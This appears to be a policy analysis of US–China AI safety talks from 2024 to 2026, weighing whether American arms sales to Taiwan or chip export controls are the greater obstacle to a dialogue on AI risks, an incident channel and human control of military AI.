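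According to sources quoted in The News International's *Trump-Xi meeting could put Taiwan arms sales in focus* (2026), Xi was also expected to press Trump to halt arms sales to Taiwan, not just delay them, on the basis of the 1982 communiqué. In that communiqué, Washington said it intended to reduce the sales gradually.

The presidents used the September visit to decide when the AI dialogue would next meet and to agree on a channel for incidents. Cancelling the summit would probably have delayed the AI talks as well, so Beijing could put them at risk without threatening them directly.

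### The talks in New York and Washington

Officials finally discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence. The two sides also discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).

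Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Diplomats and White House staff had already run a meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside those consultations. This time, the treasury secretary and the vice-premier in charge of trade discussed AI alongside tariffs and investment.

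The new setting may protect the talks from disputes over Taiwan. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, Beijing cancelled military and climate talks but not trade talks. But the AI talks could now suffer if the trade truce breaks down.

Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on 24 September. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and had added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). That week he had also told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. In the Chinese account of the meeting, which has a very different tone, Xi proposes that the two sides exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, jointly prevent its misuse and keep it under human control. Trump, in the same account, says that AI "concerns the future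 of humanity" and supports more cooperation. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes both the post and the Chinese account.

In 2023 and 2024, Washington stressed the dangers of AI in its summaries of presidential meetings, while Beijing did not mention risk or safety in its own. By September 2026, the Chinese government was stressing danger and control, and the American president did not want to intervene. This shift makes it harder to argue that Beijing treats AI safety as an American request it can refuse whenever it wants to protest.

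Both governments published the summit's results on 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In May, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had recommended a channel for AI incidents as one of several narrow projects that both sides could accept.

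The presidents did not settle their differences over Taiwan. Xi urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", which implied that Trump already held that position. Trump did not repeat the phrase, according to the German Marshall Fund. The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official* reports that David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, told CNBC the next day that policy on Taiwan had not changed. Taiwan's defence minister also said American arms sales had not changed, but the $14 billion package remained on hold, according to Newsday's *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

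On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue. He described this as part of building a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing was therefore presenting the AI talks as part of the wider relationship, which would make them easier to suspend if that relationship worsened.

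### Shenzhen and the promised November round

On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet gave different impressions of the talks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations at "a technical level" and each government had listened to the other's views, but the matter was "still a work in progress" and he had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent sounded more confident in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

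The two accounts are compatible, because Rubio was describing what officials had finished and Bessent was describing what he hoped they would do. Bessent also had more reason to promote the talks, since they were now part of the negotiations he was leading.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The presidents still made a show of friendship. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

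The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. The official Chinese account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one. The table compares that account with Bessent's remarks, as given in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

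| Subject | Chinese account | Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A proposal by Xi | An agreement between the presidents |
| Human role | AI "always remains under human control" | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes |
| Military use | No mention | AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" |
| AI safety risks | The two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against them | Unspecified "other safeguards" on military use |

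If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. A rule for all major military operations would include conventional ones, such as an attack on Taiwan or an American attempt to repel it. But his wording was loose. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major ones, and a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

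The evidence for an agreement is also weaker than it was in Lima, where both governments published the same words about human control of nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, the claim of an agreement came from Treasury Secretary Bessent in a television interview, and the Chinese government published only a general principle about AI. The two presidents may have agreed on something that Beijing preferred not to publicise, or Bessent may have read too much into Xi's words.

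Xi also told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. In the Chinese account, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, which is the standard American wording. The account does not mention arms sales.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 17 November the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and the governments had not explained who would staff the incident channel. By 5 December neither government appears to have announced that officials had held, postponed or cancelled a separate round. The Shenzhen meeting may have taken the round's place. A missed round would not by itself show that Taiwan was the cause, since the new chip limits came in the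 same week.

The presidents are next due to meet in Miami, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) leading economies on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend.

### Would the talks survive an arms sale?

In 2026 the two governments revived the AI talks, agreed on an incident channel and may have reached an understanding on military AI, all while Xi was repeating his warnings about Taiwan. But throughout this period the White House was holding back the arms package that Beijing most wanted to stop. The events of 2026 therefore show that Beijing will talk about AI while disagreeing with Washington over Taiwan, but not that it would keep talking after a major new arms sale.

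Beijing may now want AI talks for its own protection, in which case it might have held them even if Trump had approved the weapons for Taiwan. It may instead have been rewarding Trump for the delay, or at least have seen no reason to protest. Or the trade truce may explain both the arms hold and the talks. Trump wanted successful summits and trade deals, so he avoided provoking Xi over Taiwan, and the summits gave the two governments a convenient place to restart the AI talks. If this is right, the arms hold did not directly lead to the talks, but both could end if the truce collapsed.

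The public evidence is not enough to show which of these explanations is right. The reported threat to cancel Xi's visit weakens the first, because it suggests that in September Beijing was willing to give up a summit with AI on its agenda. But the threat may have been a bluff, and Beijing could have cancelled the visit while letting officials continue to discuss AI.

The talks survived other disputes. The presidents agreed to an AI dialogue despite the sanctions and spying charges in May, and they discussed AI in Shenzhen despite the chip limits in November. Beijing evidently tolerates a good deal of American pressure when it wants a meeting, but the only condition it is reported to have set for the September summit concerned arms for Taiwan.

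While no new sale was going through, Beijing also became more willing to discuss nuclear weapons than it had been in July 2024. In November 2026, with the $14 billion package on hold, Xi joined Trump and Vladimir Putin for a three-way summit that ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons. Russia's presence could also explain the change, as could Xi's wish for a successful gathering in Shenzhen.

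The December 2025 arms sale to Taiwan, the largest ever, is the best evidence that a big sale need not rule out AI talks for years. Beijing responded with sanctions and military drills but agreed to an AI dialogue within five months. The Lima statement of 2024 also supports this conclusion.

But the December case does not show whether Beijing would suspend ongoing AI talks, because there were none at the time. No presidential summit was imminent either. By the time Beijing agreed to the new dialogue in May, Washington had been holding back the next package for about four months. Xi may have agreed despite December's sale partly because he hoped to prevent another one.

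The next sale could provoke a stronger reaction than December's did. The German Marshall Fund argues that Beijing sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of American arms sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when Washington lifts it. It recommends that the administration start by notifying Congress of a small part of the package. This would also let Washington find out, with less risk, how Beijing would react while the AI dialogue is running.

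After the September summit, *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) cited analysts who said Washington might delay the arms package for Taiwan because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year. The Miami summit is the last of those meetings, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If Trump then approves the package, it will be the first major US arms sale to Taiwan since the AI dialogue resumed.

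## Beijing's view that talks depend on how Washington treats Taiwan

Whether the AI talks would survive another arms sale to Taiwan depends partly on why Beijing suspends talks. Chinese officials blame Washington, saying it keeps harming an interest that China cannot bargain over and then expects cooperation on other issues. American officials and some analysts think Beijing suspends talks to get its way on Taiwan or to avoid discussions it dislikes.

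### Core interests

Chinese officials use the term "core interests" for matters on which they will not compromise, and they seem to have brought it into diplomacy because of Taiwan. Michael Swaine, in *China's Assertive Behavior*, traces its first official use with a foreign government to January 2003, when China's foreign minister told US Secretary of State Colin Powell that Taiwan was among these interests. Over the next two years, Beijing grew very worried that Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, would seek formal independence, possibly with American backing. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, referred to China's core interests in one article in 2001 and 325 in 2010.

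In July 2009, Dai Bingguo, then the senior official in charge of foreign policy, defined China's core interests as its political system and national security, its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and the stable development of its economy and society. Swaine found that by about 2010 officials had named only China's claims to Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang as specific core interests. Taiwan still ranks highest. After the record arms sale of December 2025, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called Taiwan "the core of China's core interests", in a statement translated by Connell (2025) in *Weekly PRC Media Review*.

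Xi Jinping said in 2013 that no country should expect China to "engage in trade involving our core interests". *Securing China's core interests* (Zeng, Xiao and Breslin 2015) quotes the speech and examines 108 Chinese academic articles on core interests. About 14 per cent of the articles argued that Chinese society wanted a tougher foreign policy. The Communist Party has encouraged this demand by presenting itself as the only force able to defend the country's core interests. A Chinese leader who held friendly talks on AI safety just after a large US arms sale to Taiwan might therefore look weak at home.

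The doctrine clearly covers Taiwan, but what else it covers is less certain. Zeng and colleagues found that Chinese writers disagreed about what counted as a core interest, and that supporters of a reforestation programme had claimed the label for it. The Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *core interests* adds that party leaders now see foreign technology controls as threats to China's development interests. Beijing could therefore invoke its core interests over American chip controls too, as a second reason to hold back from AI talks.

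### Red lines and the political atmosphere

In Lima in November 2024, Xi turned this doctrine into a list for Joe Biden. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he named four red lines that the United States must not challenge:

- the Taiwan question
- democracy and human rights
- China's path and system
- China's right to development.

Xi called them "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. Biden's officials had used "guardrails" for the channels that keep competition from turning into conflict. Xi used it for American restraint, without which he thought the channels would be of little use. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the list was meant more for Donald Trump, who was about to take office, than for Biden.

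Chinese officials also say that talks need a suitable "political atmosphere", as Lin Jian did when he announced the suspension of nuclear arms control talks in July 2024. His point was that Chinese officials cannot negotiate seriously about weapons with a government that is arming Taiwan, which they regard as part of China. He did not say which sales would have to stop, or for how long, so Beijing could decide for itself when the atmosphere had improved.

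Xi put the condition more broadly when he hosted Trump in May 2026. He said the US–China relationship would enjoy "overall stability" if Washington handled Taiwan properly, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In Noury's *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan* (2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said Xi was setting boundaries from the outset rather than escalating.

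### The 1982 communiqué as a broken promise

Beijing objects to American arms sales to Taiwan partly because it thinks Washington has broken its word. In the 1982 communiqué, Washington said it intended to reduce these sales gradually, which Beijing takes as a promise to end them. *Arms sales a clear breach of promise* (2022), a China Daily editorial for the communiqué's 40th anniversary, put American sales at $192 million in 1979 and at more than $70 billion over the next 43 years. The later sales average about $1.6 billion a year, more than eight times the 1979 figure, and inflation accounts for only some of the increase. China Daily's baseline is a little unfair, because the communiqué's ceiling on sales refers to the years since 1979 and not to 1979 alone, but sales have clearly not fallen towards zero.

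Washington replies that its pledge on arms sales depended on China's peaceful intentions. The communiqué gives this reading some support. In the paragraph on peaceful resolution just before the pledge, the U.S. and Chinese governments said that a "new situation" provided "favorable conditions" for settling the dispute over arms. China's armed forces now operate around Taiwan almost daily, so an American official can argue that those conditions no longer exist. Chinese officials tend to leave this part out. When CGTN (2026) reported a defence ministry demand that Washington honour the communiqué, it quoted the pledges on arms sales but not the paragraph on peaceful resolution.

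In Lima, too, Xi complained about broken promises, telling Biden that the United States should not say one thing and do another. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, took this as a likely sign of frustration over the lack of progress on recent agreements and a warning to Trump, who had abandoned many international agreements in his first term.

Chinese officials make these points separately, and mostly about the relationship as a whole. Applied to AI, they form the following argument:

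1. Taiwan is China's most important interest, and Beijing cannot trade it for benefits elsewhere.
2. In 1982 Washington promised in writing to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, and then sold far more.
3. A government that breaks a written promise about the other side's most important interest may well break promises about lesser ones.
4. Promises about AI are especially hard to check. Beijing could not easily tell whether the US military had kept a human in charge of a weapon, for example.
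5. Beijing should therefore see Washington keep its word on Taiwan before relying on its word about AI.

The second premise is the most disputed, because it assumes the 1982 pledge was unconditional. But the argument would have some force even if Washington were right about the text, because Chinese leaders who sincerely believe Washington deceived them will be wary of its next promise and share less information.

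The conclusion gives Beijing a reason not to rely on American promises, but not a reason to refuse to talk. Governments that distrust each other can still warn each other about accidents and negotiate ways to check each other's promises. Beijing agreed to a trade truce with Washington even though it accuses Washington of breaking its word.

### Suspension as a lever

Brian Hart of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in July 2024 that Beijing suspended talks partly to "link the Taiwan issue to other issues that Washington views as important". Washington wants to talk about nuclear weapons, so Beijing attaches conditions to those talks. The State Department made a similar complaint at the time.

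In the same magazine article, Daniel Rice, a specialist on Chinese strategy at the US Marine Corps' Krulak Center, said he thought Beijing was using Taiwan as an excuse to avoid talks that might limit its nuclear build-up while its arsenal was still much smaller than America's. If Beijing is withholding AI talks to win concessions on Taiwan, it will reopen them when Washington gives way, but a concession will not help if Taiwan is an excuse and Beijing does not want the talks.

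Beijing's reported offers in September 2026 support Hart. According to AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026), sources familiar with the preparations for Xi's visit said that China had asked Washington to stop new arms sales to Taiwan, and even deliveries of weapons the island had already ordered, and was offering in return to help put pressure on Iran. Beijing was therefore offering something in exchange for what, on its own reading of the 1982 communiqué, Washington was already obliged to do, though it was not giving up a core interest.

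Beijing replies that Washington is the one using Taiwan as leverage. *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (Global Times, 2024) quoted Chinese analysts who said that the United States had spoiled the atmosphere itself and was still trying to contain China's development. About a quarter of the articles that Zeng and colleagues studied accused the United States of containing China, and many of them described Taiwan as a means of doing so. On this view, suspending talks is defensive, and Washington could end the problem by stopping arms sales to Taiwan.

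The two explanations of Beijing's motive are partly compatible, since Chinese leaders can resent the arms sales and still choose the most useful moment to protest. Swaine describes something like this after November 2009, when Barack Obama agreed to a US–China joint statement on respecting each other's core interests. Beijing then repeatedly cited the statement when it demanded changes in American behaviour, including on arms sales to Taiwan. The next joint statement, in January 2011, omitted the phrase "core interests".

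### Taiwan as one grievance among several

Gregory Kulacki's doubts about the July 2024 suspension lead to a third explanation, that Taiwan is only part of the problem. Lin also complained of other American actions without naming them, and Kulacki thinks they include tariffs, technology restrictions and more US military activity near China.

He also points to two disappointing meetings. At the official talks in Washington in November 2023, the Americans wanted to learn more about China's nuclear forces but did not. The Chinese apparently hoped that Washington would move away from "strategic competition", but saw no sign of it. Four months later, nuclear experts from the two countries met privately in Shanghai. The Chinese team, led by a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, disliked what it heard from the Americans, and one long-standing Chinese participant said he had "lost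 heart".

The Chinese experts' opinions went up to senior officials, and Kulacki thinks it highly likely that they influenced the decision to suspend the talks. He has no direct evidence, but he knows this small community of experts well, and his account explains why Beijing was already avoiding a second official round before it publicly blamed arms sales. He also maintains that Beijing was still interested in arms control. It sent 17 people to Shanghai and insisted on a session for young scholars, which suggests it expected the discussions to go on for many years.

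### What the suspensions fit

Each explanation leads to different expectations about which talks Beijing will cut, when it will do so and for how long.

| Explanation | Which talks | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US conduct on Taiwan sets the conditions (Beijing) | Any, with wider cuts after graver offences | After the US offends over Taiwan | Until US conduct improves |
| Suspension is a lever (Hart) | Those Washington wants more than Beijing does | When it might influence an American decision | Until Washington concedes, or the suspension costs Beijing too much |
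| Taiwan is one grievance among several (Kulacki) | Those that have already disappointed Beijing | When relations have soured more generally | Until relations improve, even if arms sales continue |

Hart's explanation best accounts for which talks Beijing cuts. In 2022 Beijing stopped military and climate talks, which Washington valued, but kept trade talks and contacts between the presidents, which it needed itself. Under a strict version of Beijing's doctrine, those would have stopped too. Chinese officials could answer that they are free to choose a proportionate response, but then we can't use the doctrine to predict which talks are at risk. Kulacki was writing only about arms control, and his explanation fits poorly with 2022, when Beijing cut eight kinds of cooperation within days of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

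The timing is mixed evidence on whether Beijing suspends talks in response to American actions or to influence future ones. It cut talks in 2022 and 2024 after American actions, as its own account would suggest, although it may also have meant to discourage the next one. The reported threat in September 2026 to cancel Xi's visit came before Trump had decided on the $14 billion package, when pressure could still work. By October, Taiwan had received two F-16V fighters from an earlier American sale and expected 64 more within the year. Guo repeated China's opposition to arms sales and urged Washington to act prudently, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. arms sales to China's Taiwan region* (2026). He announced no suspension of talks, and Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen six weeks later. If arming Taiwan were enough to spoil the atmosphere for talks, the arrival of the jets should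 have done so. Beijing's restraint is easier to explain if it suspends talks to put pressure on Washington, since it had less reason to do so over a sale approved years before.

Beijing's account is weakest at explaining how long suspensions last. The military talks resumed after the Woodside summit in 2023, although Washington had made no visible concession on arms. Kulacki's emphasis on the wider relationship explains this better, as does the possibility that the suspension had become too damaging for Beijing. The arms control talks are a less useful test because by November 2026, when Beijing showed more interest in discussing nuclear weapons, relations had improved and Trump was also holding back arms from Taiwan.

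The cases suggest that Taiwan gives Beijing a real and recurring reason to protest, but that what Beijing will give up in protest depends largely on its other interests. The danger to the AI talks therefore depends on how much each government wants them. In 2024 Washington was keener than Beijing to discuss AI risks, so cutting the talks should have been a tempting way to apply pressure, yet Beijing did not cut them. By September 2026 Xi was calling for human control of AI, while Trump wanted to leave the technology alone. Withholding the talks would now put less pressure on Trump personally, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put a lot into them.

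### AI and Taiwan in the same statements

Beijing's recent statements mention AI and Taiwan together but do not explicitly make one a condition of the other. In Xinhua's account of his remarks in Shenzhen, Xi warned about Taiwan directly after calling for human control of AI. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he raised the two subjects in the same order at the White House in September and said that careful handling of Taiwan would "lay a solid foundation" for strategic cooperation between the two countries. He did not say whether that cooperation included AI.

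China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, kept Taiwan and AI further apart when he briefed Chinese reporters after the September visit. In the Chinese text carried by Xinhua, he discussed Taiwan under the bilateral relationship and said that prudence on Taiwan would remove interference with strategic cooperation. He discussed AI much later, with the Middle East and other matters on which he thought the two powers had responsibilities to the world.

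This is much softer than Lin's statement in July 2024, and Beijing has not spoken about the AI talks in Lin's terms, though it could still do so. Wang said, in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), that the "respect" on which the presidents had agreed to base relations includes respect for each other's territorial integrity and core interests. During the same visit, Xi reportedly pressed Trump to delay the $14 billion package further, according to Focus Taiwan's *Support for Taiwan self-defense, freedom aligned with international interests* (2026). If Trump approves the package, Beijing could call the sale a breach of the agreed basis for relations and suspend the AI dialogue, even if it had set no conditions for the dialogue beforehand.

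## The view that technology controls are the deeper barrier

The Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024 complained about American limits on AI technology, but neither government's summary of the meeting mentions Taiwan. Some observers therefore think Taiwan is the lesser obstacle. In their view, the two countries cannot discuss AI safety seriously while one is restricting the other's computing power, even if the Taiwan Strait is calm.

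Many Chinese experts suspect that American safety proposals are a way to lock China into second place, according to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. The dangers that Americans describe seem abstract or distant to them, while export controls are hurting Chinese companies now. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Some Chinese observers think Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

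Many American officials are just as suspicious of Beijing. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He expects China to break any promise that slows it down, and thinks nobody could verify whether it had kept one. He would keep export controls out of the talks.

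The two suspicions reinforce each other. When Chinese officials bring up chips, Americans conclude that the officials do not care about safety, and the American refusal to discuss chips leads the Chinese to conclude that safety is a pretext.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train and run advanced AI models, and American companies design the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of high-end AI and supercomputing chips from companies such as Nvidia and AMD (South China Morning Post, 2024). Until then Washington had been content to stay a few years ahead of China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the new policy a "paradigm shift" that greatly accelerated China's drive to make its own chips. Washington tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024.

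Donald Trump then partly reversed course. In August 2025 he let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China for 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) said this made the controls "something like a bargaining chip". In December he announced that American companies could sell China more powerful chips for a 25 per cent share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The offer included the H200, one of Nvidia's strongest. Rules issued in January 2026 required buyers to show that they had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes. In AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, McGuire warned that the sales would triple the computing power China added in a year.

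But few sales followed. Chinese companies held off on buying, following Beijing's guidance, and in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported. Trump said in May that the Chinese had not approved purchases because "they want to develop their own", according to Fudan University.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted against a way round the controls. A Chinese company could rent time on American chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, and the chips never had to enter China. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the new rule's two main parts:

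- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies based in China, if its computing power is above a set threshold. By the usual formula, about 760 H200 chips would reach it.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

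The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent was therefore leading the AI talks with China while his department drafted new limits on China's access to AI.

### Who went to Geneva and what they wanted

The best evidence for the technology view comes from the Geneva meeting, where about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours (The Japan Times, 2024). Several American accounts describe a mismatch between the delegations. McGuire writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says much the same in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*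 (2026).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, both responsible for technology policy | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others present | Officials from the White House, State Department and Commerce Department | Officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
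| Main concerns | Extreme risks from advanced AI; China's misuse of AI | US technology controls; a leading role for the United Nations in governing AI |
| Ruled out beforehand | Bargaining over technology controls; joint research | Nothing publicly |

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) shows that China sent both diplomats and officials from several agencies that regulate or promote AI. The two delegations differed more in who led them and what they had come to discuss. According to Project Syndicate, Chinese leaders saw the meeting as mainly about relations with Washington and did not want to leave those to technical experts.

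According to four people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. But a senior American official had already told reporters before the meeting that US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

Most of the detail comes from Americans, who have some reason to blame the other delegation. But the Chinese summary, as translated by Geopolitechs, supports their account on the main point, since it records a "stern stance" on American restrictions.

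### Why no second round followed

Despite the disappointment in Geneva, both governments reaffirmed the presidents' agreement to hold talks, so Geopolitechs expected another round. Sullivan believed that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere about the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans. Biden's term ended without a second meeting.

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but "they didn't seem particularly interested". In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought of AI as a race only one country could win. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he would be "very wary" of an AI channel because he thought it would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

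In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it publicly. Fear of the model led officials in both capitals to explore new talks within weeks, although most chip controls were still in force and the Taiwan dispute was no closer to a settlement. This suggests that neither dispute had been enough to prevent talks for two years, and that American indifference was a major reason they had not taken place. The evidence is not clear-cut, however, because Beijing had less to complain about on both subjects by the spring. In January 2026 Washington had allowed H200 chip sales and begun holding back the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan.

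### "Chips for safety"

If technology controls are the main barrier, Washington could offer to relax them. Singer describes a "chips for safety" deal in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, holds a similar view. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that the technology controls had failed and that the two countries should negotiate an AI safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. He thinks Washington could compromise on the controls because China has built powerful AI despite them. According to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, he also called the controls "an act of aggression".

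Singer rejects such a deal, and so do most of the American specialists who have written about it. One difficulty is that Washington could not take the chips back once China had them, but Beijing could drop its safety commitments and Washington might not find out.

McGuire also thinks that easing the controls would make China less willing to accept limits, because it would have a better chance of catching up. In May 2026 he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States, and he would tighten the controls until the gap was 18 to 24 months. At that point, he argues, Beijing would be frightened enough of American models to want limits on both sides, and would comply for fear that Washington would catch it cheating. Anthropic favours tighter controls because, it argues, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less if Chinese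 models caught up.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that tighter restrictions would make technical talks on safety harder, and says Anthropic has not explained how the talks would survive them. His objection also applies to McGuire's plan. Chinese experts already suspect that Washington uses safety talks to keep China behind, and McGuire would combine the talks with an open campaign to put it further behind. McGuire might still be right that fear would eventually change Beijing's mind, as Mythos seems to have helped do in 2026. But by his own account, an effective agreement would have to wait until the gap had widened, and a serious accident or attack might happen before then.

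MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that each government share its methods for testing models and reducing risks without asking for anything in return. They would leave export controls to a separate forum, and they say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models. This requires little trust because neither government has to rely on a promise, but it would achieve less than a bargain would, since neither side would have to stop doing anything.

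Washington let Nvidia and AMD export AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, which makes it harder to tell Beijing that the export controls are too important to bargain over. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that the levy could damage the credibility of the controls in this way.

However, Beijing may not want the chips enough for such a deal to work. Chip controls were "notably absent" from the Beijing summit in May 2026, partly because China had become less anxious for relief as it built up its own industry, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). China is already turning down H200s, so it will not concede much to get more of them. It would probably want the best chips or the machines to make them, which Washington is least willing to sell.

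### Comparing chips with Taiwan

If technology controls were the stronger barrier, we would expect Beijing to break off talks after a new chip restriction, even when Washington had done nothing new on Taiwan. If Taiwan were the stronger barrier, we would expect Beijing to break off talks after an arms sale to Taiwan or an official visit there, even with no new chip restriction. If talks went ahead after either kind of provocation, that would suggest that this kind of provocation isn't enough on its own to stop them.

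| Date | US action on Taiwan | US action on technology | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit | Nothing comparable | Beijing cut off military and climate talks, among others |
| October 2022 | Nothing comparable | First broad chip controls | Biden and Xi met in Bali the next month |
| July 2024 | Recent arms sales | Existing controls | Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks |
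| October–November 2024 | Arms sales of about $2 billion | Existing controls | Xi met Biden, but China's defence minister refused to meet his US counterpart |
| December 2025 | Record arms sale | H200 sales allowed | There were no AI talks to suspend |
| October 2026 | New arms package on hold | Federal civilian agencies told to stop using Chinese AI | Beijing urged Washington to use the AI dialogue |
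| November 2026 | New arms package on hold | Limits on remote computing | Xi met Trump three days later |

Pelosi's visit is the clearest case of Beijing stopping talks over Taiwan alone. The first broad chip controls came two months later, so they cannot have been the cause. There is no equally clear case of Beijing stopping talks over technology controls. The closest is the absence of a second round of AI talks in 2024, but Beijing never announced that it was refusing one, and the American election is at least as good an explanation.

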